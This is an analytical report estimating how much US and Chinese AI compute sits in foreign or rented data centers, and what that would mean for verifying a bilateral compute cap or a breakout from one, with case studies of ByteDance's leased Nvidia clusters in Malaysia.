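# Offshore and rented AI compute in a US or Chinese breakout from a compute cap

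## Compute abroad, compute caps and breakout: the basic ideas

A Chinese company might train AI models over the internet on a chip that sits in a Malaysian data center, belongs to a Singaporean company, and was designed and sold by Nvidia, an American firm. Whose chip it is hardly matters in ordinary commerce, because the contracts settle who pays whom. But if the United States and China agreed to limit the computing power that each may devote to AI, someone would have to determine which country's total the chip belongs in, and whether the Chinese company could still use it a week after the agreement collapsed.

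Compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, comes mostly from specialized chips in data centers. Compute is offshore when the chips are outside the country whose firms own, operate or use them. Chinese AI companies rent Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia and elsewhere, while American cloud companies build their own data centers in the Gulf and in allied countries.

The Malaysian chip is an invented example, but it resembles a real case. Reuters journalists reviewed internal records of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips. The records show about $13.3 billion of deals in 2024 and 2025, according to their story in The Straits Times, *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). That total adds together contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions. A Singapore unit of the Chinese technology group Alibaba appears often, with agreements for Nvidia systems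 and computing capacity that run through 2028. Another $300 million or so of the paperwork is between Megaspeed's own Singaporean and Malaysian subsidiaries, so even "the Singaporean owner" can be two companies in two countries.

### Four links to a chip

A chip's location, owner, operator and user can each link it to a country. Phrases such as "Chinese compute" don't distinguish between these links, which does no harm as long as all four are to the same country.

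A chip's host state is the state where the chip is located. Its police can enter the building, its grid supplies the power, and its customs officers can stop the chip from leaving. The owner holds title to the chip and can sell it, move it or pledge it to a bank. The operator runs the machines day to day. Its staff have the passwords and building keys, so they can shut a customer out within minutes. The user is the company whose programs run on the chip. It may have neither title nor keys, but it decides which model the chip helps to train and may be the only party that knows which model that is.

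A company's home state is the state where it has its headquarters. A chip's owner and user can have different home states. The Malaysian chip's host state is Malaysia, its owner's home state is Singapore, and its user's home state is China.

Nvidia has none of the four links to a chip it has sold, since it neither owns nor runs the chip. But American export-control law, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, still applies to certain hardware after the sale, so the US government may have a say over a chip that no American company owns, operates or uses.

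The location, operator and user of AI chips can each be tied to a different country, as a case in Norway shows. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, described a filing by Nscale, a British cloud firm with a data center in Norway. Nscale's customer for the chips was Spring (SG), a Singapore company that accounted for 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Spring is a subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok. The chips were therefore in Norway and the operator was British, while the user was Singaporean or Chinese, depending on whether one counts the subsidiary or its parent.

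American AI companies also depend on other firms' chips, but those firms are usually American too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public database by a research group that tracks AI's inputs, lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers of compute, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Neither lab owns most of the compute it uses. If one of these suppliers serves an American lab from a building in the Gulf, the location is foreign but the other three links are to the United States. When a Chinese lab rents chips in Malaysia from a Singaporean firm, the only link to China is the lab's use of them. This difference affects nearly everything a government might try to do with the chips.

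### Units and landlords

An accelerator is a chip built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's H100 or its newer B200. Because accelerators differ so much in speed, analysts convert chip counts into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. (An 8-bit operation is a calculation on numbers stored in eight binary digits. Using fewer digits reduces precision but increases speed.) Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. For chips that cannot calculate in 8 bits, Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead.

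US export rules use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Multiplying by bit length offsets the gain from lower precision, so a chip that runs twice as fast in 8 bits as in 16 has the same TPP either way. Aggregate TPP is the total across many chips and measures a whole data center. Both units are based on peak speed and leave out memory and the connections between chips, which large training runs depend on heavily.

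Customers rent much of this hardware through the cloud. They send their data and programs over a network and pay for time on chips that stay in the provider's data center. The largest data center companies, called hyperscalers, are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, on some lists, Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that they own most of the world's AI compute, but they also rent from other companies. Meta has signed cloud deals with Google and CoreWeave, and Microsoft rents capacity from smaller cloud firms and resells it to its own customers, so a chip can pass through several renters before it reaches its final user.

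Those smaller cloud firms are known as neoclouds, and they have grown fast in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed was founded only in 2023 but became Nvidia's largest customer in the region, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Another neocloud, the Singapore-founded Aolani (2026), announced in September that it would install 22,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips at sites in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, for a total of more than 48,000 chips on just over 100 megawatts. A month later it signed letters of intent for a further 500 megawatts in Malaysia, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026).

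Companies often announce capacity in megawatts. The September figures imply about 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other overheads, so 500 megawatts could support roughly 240,000 chips of that type. But a letter of intent covers only planned capacity, which estimates of offshore compute have to count separately from installed capacity.

### Caps, breakout and the time it takes

A compute cap is an agreed limit on a state's AI compute. A cap on holdings would limit how much compute a state may have, for instance in H100e, while a cap on training would limit how much it could use to train a model, regardless of how much it has. Inspectors checking holdings must find the chips and decide whose they are. If the cap is on training, they must know what the chips are doing, which for a rented chip means knowing what the customer is doing.

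Breakout means abandoning such a cap, openly or in secret, in order to train a model that it forbids. The word comes from nuclear arms control, where breakout time is the time a state would need to make enough material for one bomb. For AI, breakout time is the time from the decision to break out to the finished model. Its most calculable part is the training itself:

**training time = C ÷ (N × P × U)**

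- **C** is the number of arithmetic operations that the model needs for its training. It grows with the size of the model and the amount of data.
- **N** is the number of chips at work on the run.
- **P** is the peak number of operations per second of one chip.
- **U** is the share of that peak which the chips achieve in practice. It lies between 0 and 1, because chips wait for data and for one another, and some of them fail.

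The answer is in seconds. If there are several kinds of chip, N × P becomes the sum of their peak speeds, which equals the total in H100e multiplied by the speed of one H100. H100e is based on 8-bit speed, but a developer may train partly or wholly in 16 bits. If the chips run half as fast in 16 bits, using their 8-bit speed for a run done entirely in 16 bits gives half the true training time.

The formula also treats N as a single pool. Chips in two countries must exchange results over long-distance links to work on one model, and waiting for those results lowers U. Suppose a state doubles its chips by adding a foreign cluster of equal size, and U falls by a quarter. Effective speed rises by half, so training time falls by a third, whereas with a perfect link it would fall by half. A single large cluster abroad may therefore be more useful in a breakout than the same number of chips scattered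 over ten sites.

Breakout time is longer than training time. The state first has to gather the chips, clear other work off them, move data and code into place and run smaller experiments. After the main run, it has to train the raw model further to make it usable. C also falls over time, because better methods reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability. A fixed cap on the number of chips therefore allows the training of a more capable model each year.

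### What offshore compute does to a cap

Offshore compute can add to a breakout. The formula counts every chip that works on the run, whoever owns it, so a state that kept to its limit at home could still raise N by directing its firms' foreign chips, owned or rented, to the forbidden model. For Chinese companies, renting can also raise P. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under license. The B200s that ByteDance used in Norway are from a later, faster generation.

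But a state can also lose offshore compute, and is most likely to lose it in a crisis. The host state can close the site, the operator can lock out the customer, and the government behind the export controls can forbid the service. In mid-November the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said that remote access "has been curtailed", AsiaOne reported. American firms run a similar risk wherever a foreign government controls the land and the power supply. The harm from a loss depends on when it happens. If a quarter of the chips drop out and the others keep working as efficiently as before, the rest of the run takes a third longer, which is a serious delay in the first week but trivial by the last. The loss is worse if the only saved copy of the half-trained model is on the lost machines.

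These two effects lead the two governments to assess the same chips differently. A government planning a breakout would be unwise to rely on a rented cluster that its rival could get shut off. A cautious rival will still count that cluster in full, since it cannot be sure of getting it shut off in time.

The third difficulty is that offshore compute can go uncounted. Epoch AI's tally, one of the most detailed public ones, counts chips by owner, so chips that a lab rents from a cloud company appear under the cloud company's name. The tally does not record where chips are, and its figures for China leave out smuggled hardware. These choices are sensible for a study of ownership, but an inspector who relied on the tally would miss the Chinese use of a Singaporean firm's chips in Malaysia. Company documents may not help much. Morales points out that Nscale did not mention ByteDance directly in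 its papers for an American stock-market listing, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer.

Hardware is also sometimes found where a register would not have listed it. Bloomberg reported in late November that two Chinese firms had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation of the B200, in a Shanghai data center with ties to Megaspeed's founder. Inspectors could also make the opposite error and count a chip twice, as they would with the Malaysian chip if one counted by location and another by user.

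### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have no compute cap. Researchers outside government have drafted treaty texts, but the two leaders set no limit on chips or training when they agreed on AI talks, warnings and human control in the autumn of 2026.

President Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. Afterwards the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, and a channel between the two governments for AI incidents. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet, which promised the next exchange by November. The Chinese side confirmed both steps in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), but used the term AI.

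Neither side defined an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each government would have to tell the other. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, quickly set a limit, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan (2026) reported his remark alongside the announcement in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. A cap between two states would not necessarily be global governance, but a cap with inspectors in third countries would come closer to it than anything Washington has accepted so far.

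Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, and the Chinese and American accounts of the meeting differ. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The Chinese account doesn't mention this agreement, so the American account is the only source for it so far. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

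Washington issued its new restrictions on rented compute three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes the two leaders left open. They expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

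## How much American and Chinese compute is outside the home country

Researchers have estimated both countries' offshore compute from company accounts, customs records, indictments and press reports. Their figures suggest that Chinese companies were renting about 1 million H100e abroad around the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute they could use. American companies owned perhaps 2.4 million H100e abroad, about 15% of their total. The 1 million and 2.4 million figures could each be off by a factor of two, and they overlap because some of the chips that Chinese companies rent belong to American companies.

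### The world total and its owners

Epoch AI uses reported revenue and average prices to estimate how many chips each designer has sold, then divides them among owners. Its *Methodology* shows that the evidence for this division is often indirect. Nvidia tells investors that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data center revenue, and Epoch AI splits that half using analysts' estimates and the customers' capital spending. For CoreWeave, it estimates the number of chips from electrical power. The chips that CoreWeave added in 2024 drew about 1,470 watts each, including the servers around them. With higher wattages for newer chips, the 850 megawatts that CoreWeave reported at the end of 2025 come to roughly 780,000 H100e.

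Buyers worldwide had acquired about 20 million H100e of compute by the end of 2025, but not all of it was running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the amount in operation at about 16 million H100e if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two.

The total for 2026 is less certain. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that more than 60 very large sites, in operation or under construction in July, had a capacity of about 12 million H100e, or 27% of the world's deployed compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million. Sales figures imply a lower total. The stock tripled to 20 million in 2025, so about 13 million must have been sold that year, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts growth in quarterly sales at about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, buyers would have added another 13 million in the first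 half of 2026, for a total of 33 million. Liang's 12 million includes unfinished sites, which may explain part of the gap. Most estimates of offshore compute stop at the end of 2025, so it is better to compare them with the 20 million.

Epoch AI has variously put the five big hyperscalers' share of AI compute at around 60%, about two-thirds and over 70%. The figures differ mainly because they measure different things. The 60% is their share of Nvidia's chips alone. Google and Amazon also design their own chips and, by Epoch AI's accounting, own all of them, which raises the five companies' share of all AI compute to 71% at the end of 2025. Excluding Google's TPUs, almost 4 million H100e, from both the companies' holdings and the world total lowers the 71% to about 64%, and excluding Amazon's chips would lower it further. The share of all AI compute has also risen over time, from 63% in early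 2024. "About two-thirds" is a loose rounding of the 71%.

China's share was just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). This figure covers Nvidia and AMD chips that mainland companies bought legally, plus Huawei chips. It excludes smuggled and rented chips, so it greatly understates the compute Chinese companies can use.

### Chips inside China

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* is a pair of articles that try to fill in the missing parts. ChinaTalk is a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. In the first article its analyst Aqib Zakaria added up the chips that Chinese companies could have obtained through each channel:

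| Channel | Location | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign purchases | China | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | China | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented through the cloud | Abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| **Total** | | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** |

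The legal purchases and Chinese-made chips overlap with Epoch AI's 5%. They total about 1.36 million H100e, while Epoch AI counts a little over 1 million. Most of the difference is some 200,000 H100e from Chinese designers smaller than Huawei, which Epoch AI does not track. The smuggled and rented chips are not included in the 5%, but they are in the world total because Nvidia recorded a sale for each of them. Epoch AI's ownership figures list them under the cloud companies or in a large category called "Other".

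Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate for smuggling, 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure combines two estimates, one from the export side and one from the Chinese side. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100e. Epoch AI discounts these allegations for possible error, then scales them up on the assumption that outsiders detect only about a quarter of smuggling, which gives 530,000. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers by their likely sales, which gives 700,000. The range is so wide because nobody can observe the detection rate, and Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

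Epoch AI's figure should replace ChinaTalk's 452,000, since both cover the same chips. It is higher mostly because Epoch AI assumes more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. This substitution raises China's total to about 3 million H100e.

Smuggled chips are in China and rented chips are abroad, so the two should not overlap, but chips whose location is unknown could still be counted twice. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's inspections found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the missing 50,000, or about 111,000 H100e, as possible smuggling. If they turned up in an unlisted Malaysian building, they would be offshore compute, and a researcher who added them to the rental total would also have to remove them from the smuggling estimate.

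Customs records provide a partial check on ChinaTalk's estimate that 1.8 million H100e are inside China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Ten percent of a world total of 20 million H100e is 2 million, which is close to ChinaTalk's figure. However, the customs data run into 2026, when the world total was larger, so the match is less close than this calculation suggests. China's share is 18% by number of chips, because Chinese buyers depend more on slower models (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*).

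In the second ChinaTalk article, Nick Corvino also estimated 2.8 million, starting from demand. The agreement is weak support for the figure, though ChinaTalk presents it as encouraging. Corvino estimated that running AI models for users in China keeps 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Deployed chips are busy about 55% of the time, so this work needs 431,000. Training needs another 128,000, for a total of about 558,000. Corvino then divided by 20%, the assumed share of all China's chips in use at a given moment, to get 2.8 million.

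That last step seems to discount for idle chips twice. If only 20% of all chips are working at any moment, the total should be the average compute in use divided by 20%. Training uses about 34,000 H100e on average over a year. Adding the 237,000 gives 271,000, and dividing that by 20% gives about 1.4 million, half of Corvino's result. The 20% utilization rate is also a guess. Under Corvino's method, a 10% rate gives a total of 5.6 million, and a 30% rate gives 1.9 million. The method also counts workloads wherever they run, so it cannot separate chips in China from rented ones.

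A large stock of chips that falls between the categories has since built up. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval to import them to the mainland. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the stockpile would exceed ChinaTalk's estimate of all the foreign compute China had bought legally. The chips are not powered and would add nothing to a training run until someone installed them. A cap on holdings would probably still count them at once, since Hong Kong is Chinese territory.

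### What Chinese companies rent

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, tried to bound the rentals from both sides. The upper bound begins with the 20 million H100e sold from 2022 through 2025 and removes what Chinese customers could not be renting:

1. King first takes out chips sold to China and to companies that have no cloud business. This leaves 16 million. Epoch AI's figures support the step: Meta, xAI and Chinese buyers together owned about 4 million.
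2. Compute that cloud companies had committed to American frontier labs comes off next, leaving 11 million. This also looks about right. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were using 4.5 million H100e between them at the end of 2025, and King allowed for data centers that opened as late as May 2026.
3. A closer look at Epoch AI's "Other" owners, some of which do not rent out chips, accounts for most or all of the last cut, to 9 million.

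The 9 million figure is an upper bound, and King does not think the true figure is close to it. Chinese companies could reach it only by renting nearly everything on the market, leaving almost nothing for customers such as banks, universities and European start-ups. Google also needs part of its fleet for search and advertising.

The lower bound, 670,000 H100e, is based on rentals that journalists and other researchers have reported. King considers it the more likely figure, provided the reports are accurate. It excludes deals that were not made public, and cloud companies have little reason to publicize them. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, and none gave a figure.

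ChinaTalk's estimate of 1,026,000 makes some allowance for unreported deals. Zakaria gave each known project a range of possible sizes, added ranges for Chinese rentals in American, European and other Asian data centers, and included a multiplier for undiscovered deals. The estimate is the median total from a simulation that repeatedly drew a value from every range and added them up. ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, contributes more uncertainty than any other single project. The multiplier is harder to defend because there is little evidence of how many deals remain hidden.

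In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A B200 provides about as much compute as 2.5 H100s, so the deal covers about 37,500 H100e. It would take 27 deals of that size to reach a million H100e.

King's lower bound and ChinaTalk's simulation draw on many of the same reports and estimate the same stock of chips, so their figures can't be added together. King's figure of 670,000 is well within ChinaTalk's range, so the two agree more closely than their headline numbers suggest. ChinaTalk also finds 1.8 million H100e inside China. Combined with its range for rentals, this means that offshore chips made up between 25% and 50% of the compute Chinese companies could use, with a middle value of 36%. King's lower bound gives 27% with the same domestic figure.

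The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance already train their latest models in Southeast Asian data centers. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies could use the rented chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but that delay would hardly matter for a run that stays inside one building in Johor. Chinese law on exporting user data may be a bigger obstacle, as one of ChinaTalk's readers pointed out.

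### American chips abroad

There is less evidence for American companies. Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls it "fairly common" for the American hyperscalers to build abroad but gives no figure. Adding up known sites does not provide one either, because the large campuses with public records hold only about a quarter of the world's compute. An older dataset of known sites, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), put 75% of the computing power it tracked in the United States and 15% in China, but such a list can easily miss a hyperscaler's many smaller foreign sites.

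Comparing ownership with location gives a rough estimate of how much American compute is abroad. If American companies own a larger share of the world's compute than the United States contains, the excess must be in other countries. The five hyperscalers own 71%, CoreWeave about 4% and xAI about 3%, for a total of about 78%. Smaller American cloud companies, Tesla, the national laboratories and others own an unknown part of the remainder, and 0 to 8 points is a reasonable allowance for them. The United States contains 72% of the world's compute, but foreign companies own some of that. Their share is probably small, and the table includes 0 to 4 points for it.

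| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| American-owned share of world compute | 78% | 82% | 86% |
| Share located in the United States | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Part of that with foreign owners | 0% | 2% | 4% |
| American-owned and abroad, share of world | 6% | 12% | 18% |
| **Offshore share of American-owned compute** | **8%** | **15%** | **21%** |
| H100e sold by the end of 2025 | 1.2 million | 2.4 million | 3.6 million |

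Since about four-fifths of the chips sold were running, the working stock abroad was between 1 and 3 million H100e.

This method subtracts one large estimate from another, so small errors in either one matter. If the 72% includes the first half of 2026, when the United States took 78% of new compute, the US share at the end of 2025 was nearer 68%, and the middle estimate rises to 20%. But 何 also cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate of about 75% for that date, which would lower the middle estimate to 11%. Customs records are also imperfect, and two countries' figures for the same trade can differ widely. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports. Epoch AI reads the mismatch as a sign of smuggling.

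Investment figures suggest that no single region holds most of the American offshore total. The Carnegie Endowment puts American hyperscalers' investment in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand at more than $21 billion. Even if all of that went on Blackwell systems at about $50,000 per chip, it would buy only around 1 million H100e, and much of it goes on land, buildings and power. Chinese customers have also reserved much of the region's new capacity on contracts of five to seven years. Any capacity they reserved in American-owned sites counts toward both countries' offshore totals.

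Counting compute by who uses it would also change the American figure, because American companies rent from foreign ones. Nvidia attributed about 15% of its 2025 data center revenue to "sovereign AI", a marketing term for projects that foreign governments champion. Most of the customers were in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain. The owners are often local cloud companies, some of which rent to American firms. The table leaves out this rented compute because the amount is unknown.

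### The American share through 2030

The offshore share in 2030 will depend mostly on where companies put chips they have not yet bought, because the stock is growing so fast. If the American-owned stock doubles every year, the chips in it at the end of 2025 will make up only 3% of the total by the end of 2030. Doubling would be a slowdown from 2025, when the world total tripled. Epoch AI warns that spending on AI infrastructure, now approaching $1 trillion a year, may not keep growing as it has, so projections should also include a slower path of 50% a year.

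Both paths in the projection start from 16.4 million American-owned H100e at the end of 2025, with 2.4 million of them abroad, and assume that no chips retire. Each case also assumes that a constant share of new chips goes abroad. The low case uses 7%, which comes from putting the 78% of early 2026 into the middle column of the previous table. The middle case uses 15%, the share of the existing stock that is abroad. The high case uses 25%, which is a judgment. It assumes that campuses in the Gulf, Europe and Asia open largely as announced while power shortages and local opposition hold back construction in the United States.

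| New chips placed abroad | Offshore at end of 2030, stock doubles yearly | Offshore at end of 2030, stock grows 50% yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 7% (38 million H100e) | 8% (10 million H100e) |
| 15% | 15% (79 million H100e) | 15% (19 million H100e) |
| 25% | 25% (130 million H100e) | 24% (29 million H100e) |

The speed of growth hardly affects the offshore share, although it greatly affects the number of chips. Most of the change comes early, and with yearly doubling the share would already be between 9% and 22% by the end of 2027.

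These figures count delivered chips. If installation still takes three months, the number of chips running would be about a sixth lower with yearly doubling and a tenth lower on the slower path. Only the high case includes announced capacity, and it would require a great deal of it. On the slower path, moving from the middle case to the high one requires almost 11 million more H100e abroad. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, fits about 864 H100e into each megawatt of power for computing, and at that density the extra chips would need more than 12 gigawatts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects 9 gigawatts for the world's largest machine in 2030. More efficient chips would need less power.

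No comparable projection is possible for China. The Federal Reserve (2026) omitted Chinese projects from its chart of planned AI clusters through 2030 because it had too little information about them. The amount of compute that Chinese companies can rent also depends heavily on American policy, and the most detailed forecast so far is about that policy.

### Two American policies and the gap with China

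In *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2, 2026), Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds of the research firm Rhodium Group project the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese companies, at home or through rental. In the permissive scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies keep renting compute but steers them to American hyperscalers. In the strict scenario, it effectively controls rental and smuggling and stops licensing H200 sales to China. Each scenario has two versions, depending on how well China expands its own chip production.

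| | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive policy | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Strict policy | 12x | 17x | 5x |

Under the permissive policy, the gap peaks in 2027 and then narrows even if China's chip industry underperforms, because Chinese companies can rent some of the compute that American companies build. Strict enforcement first widens the gap from 6x to 12x. After that, the outcome depends mainly on Chinese chip production, which is why the two results for 2030 differ so much.

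The policies are easier to compare using Chinese companies' compute as a percentage of the compute in the United States. A gap of 17x means 6%, 5x means 20%, and 3x means 33%. If the American total is about the same in every case, successful domestic chip production in China adds 13 or 14 percentage points under either policy. Switching from the strict policy to the permissive one adds the same amount, whether production is weak or strong. Access to American chips would therefore add about as much to Chinese companies' compute in 2030 as a successful Chinese chip industry.

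The ratio counts American compute by location and Chinese compute by use, so a chip that an American company owns in Malaysia and rents to ByteDance counts only toward the Chinese side. If ByteDance rented the same chip in Virginia, it would count toward both sides. American-owned chips abroad that serve American customers count toward neither. Including all American-owned offshore compute, at the middle estimate of 12% of the world total, would increase the American side by about a sixth and raise the ratio from 7x to roughly 8x.

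At the end of 2025, there were about 14.4 million H100e in the United States and 2.8 million available to Chinese companies, a ratio of 5 to 1. Chinese companies rented about 1 million of their 2.8 million, and without that rented compute the ratio would have been 8 to 1.

Rhodium Group expects actual policy to fall between its two scenarios, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation. Epoch AI's forecasts of Chinese production are closer to the weak version. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if Huawei cannot obtain foreign memory chips. If Chinese production is that weak, American rules on rental, smuggling and chip sales would decide whether the gap in 2030 is 5x or 17x.

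## Chinese labs' leased clusters in Malaysia and Thailand

Chinese labs rent chips in Southeast Asia mainly to train models. The chips they already have in China can handle much of the work of running finished models for users. The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026) describes companies that train on Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asian data centers and then run the models in China on chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers.

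### Training abroad, serving at home

Training and serving a model need different hardware. In training, thousands of chips work on one model for weeks and constantly exchange results, so the fastest chips with the best connections have a large advantage. Serving can be split among small groups of chips, each holding its own copy of the model and answering its own users, so a slow chip with plenty of memory can do well.

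Nvidia designed one such chip, the H20, for the Chinese market. It has about 15% of the H100's peak speed but slightly more memory. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, uses H20s to serve its Kimi K3, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware, and recommends at least 64 of them for each installation. But Moonshot soon ran out of capacity and put new subscribers on a waiting list, so a lab that brings its model home may still lack enough chips to run it.

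In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data and planned to take the finished models back to China, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). Carrying drives can be faster than sending the data over a network. A petabyte (a million gigabytes) of images and video would take nine days to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second line.

The finished model is much smaller. It consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has the weights and suitable chips can run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to LMSYS (2026), a group that develops software for serving AI models. The released version stores each weight in about 4 bits, or half a byte, so the model is roughly 1.4 terabytes. It would fit on one portable drive, and sending it over the same line would take about 19 minutes.

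### ByteDance's cluster in Malaysia

The largest lease with public details is between ByteDance and the neocloud Aolani. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that they planned to install about 500 Nvidia systems, containing roughly 36,000 chips, in Malaysia. Aivres, a California server maker, would assemble the systems. Aolani would buy, own and operate them, and ByteDance would use them for research and development. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* reports that Aolani has a holding structure in the Cayman Islands, which makes even the owner's home country debatable.

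Some reports mention B200 chips and others GB200 systems, but they describe the same hardware. A GB200 combines B200 accelerators with an Nvidia general-purpose processor. Each GB200 NVL72 rack contains 72 B200s, so 500 racks contain 36,000, or about 90,000 H100e. That is almost 9% of ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute Chinese companies rent abroad. ByteDance was also considering a cluster of more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia.

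In March, nearly all of this was still a plan. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that the hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion "if the plan goes through". Aolani's spokesperson told the Journal that the company was then operating about $100 million worth of hardware, or 4% of the planned amount. Aolani had been leasing H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025, so at least some of its working hardware predated Blackwell. Initial payments for the Blackwell systems had reportedly gone through, but it was unclear who was funding the expansion.

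Aolani's later announcements don't show how much of the plan went ahead. In September it announced a total of 48,000 chips, including 22,000 Blackwell Ultras. That leaves about 26,000 others, fewer than the 36,000 in the March plan, so the total could include the full order only if Blackwell Ultras replaced some of the B200s. Electricity probably didn't limit the plan. According to Xinhua, Aolani had committed to about 80 megawatts in Malaysia in 2026, which would be enough for 40,000 chips at 2 kilowatts each. Aolani did not say how many chips were already running, and its list of intended customers was too general to show whether ByteDance was one of them.

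Any systems still on order may also need a new assembler. Nvidia now says it is completing a review of Aivres and does not plan to sell to it, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). Aivres has ownership ties to Inspur, a large Chinese server maker that the US blacklisted in 2023.

### The law before November 2026

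ByteDance could not buy a B200 but could rent one in Malaysia, because the 2023 American export rules regulated where a chip went and who received it, but generally not who used it over a network. The cloud provider, Aolani, was not a Chinese company, shipments to Malaysia typically needed no export license, and ByteDance was not on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that the rules allowed such clouds by design and that their business would bring money and jobs to the United States.

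On November 6, 2026, Hess (2026) wrote in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that American law still did not restrict cloud providers from selling compute to Chinese companies. Many US politicians considered this a loophole. Chinese companies could even rent chips in data centers inside the United States, so the chips did not have to cross a border. Press reports in 2024 said ByteDance was renting Nvidia chips from Oracle there, and ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese rentals includes American data centers.

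The first of two limits was on ownership. A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary could not lawfully buy the restricted chips, even for use in Malaysia. In May 2026, while US officials were examining shipments to such subsidiaries, a government memo reaffirmed the ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese companies, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

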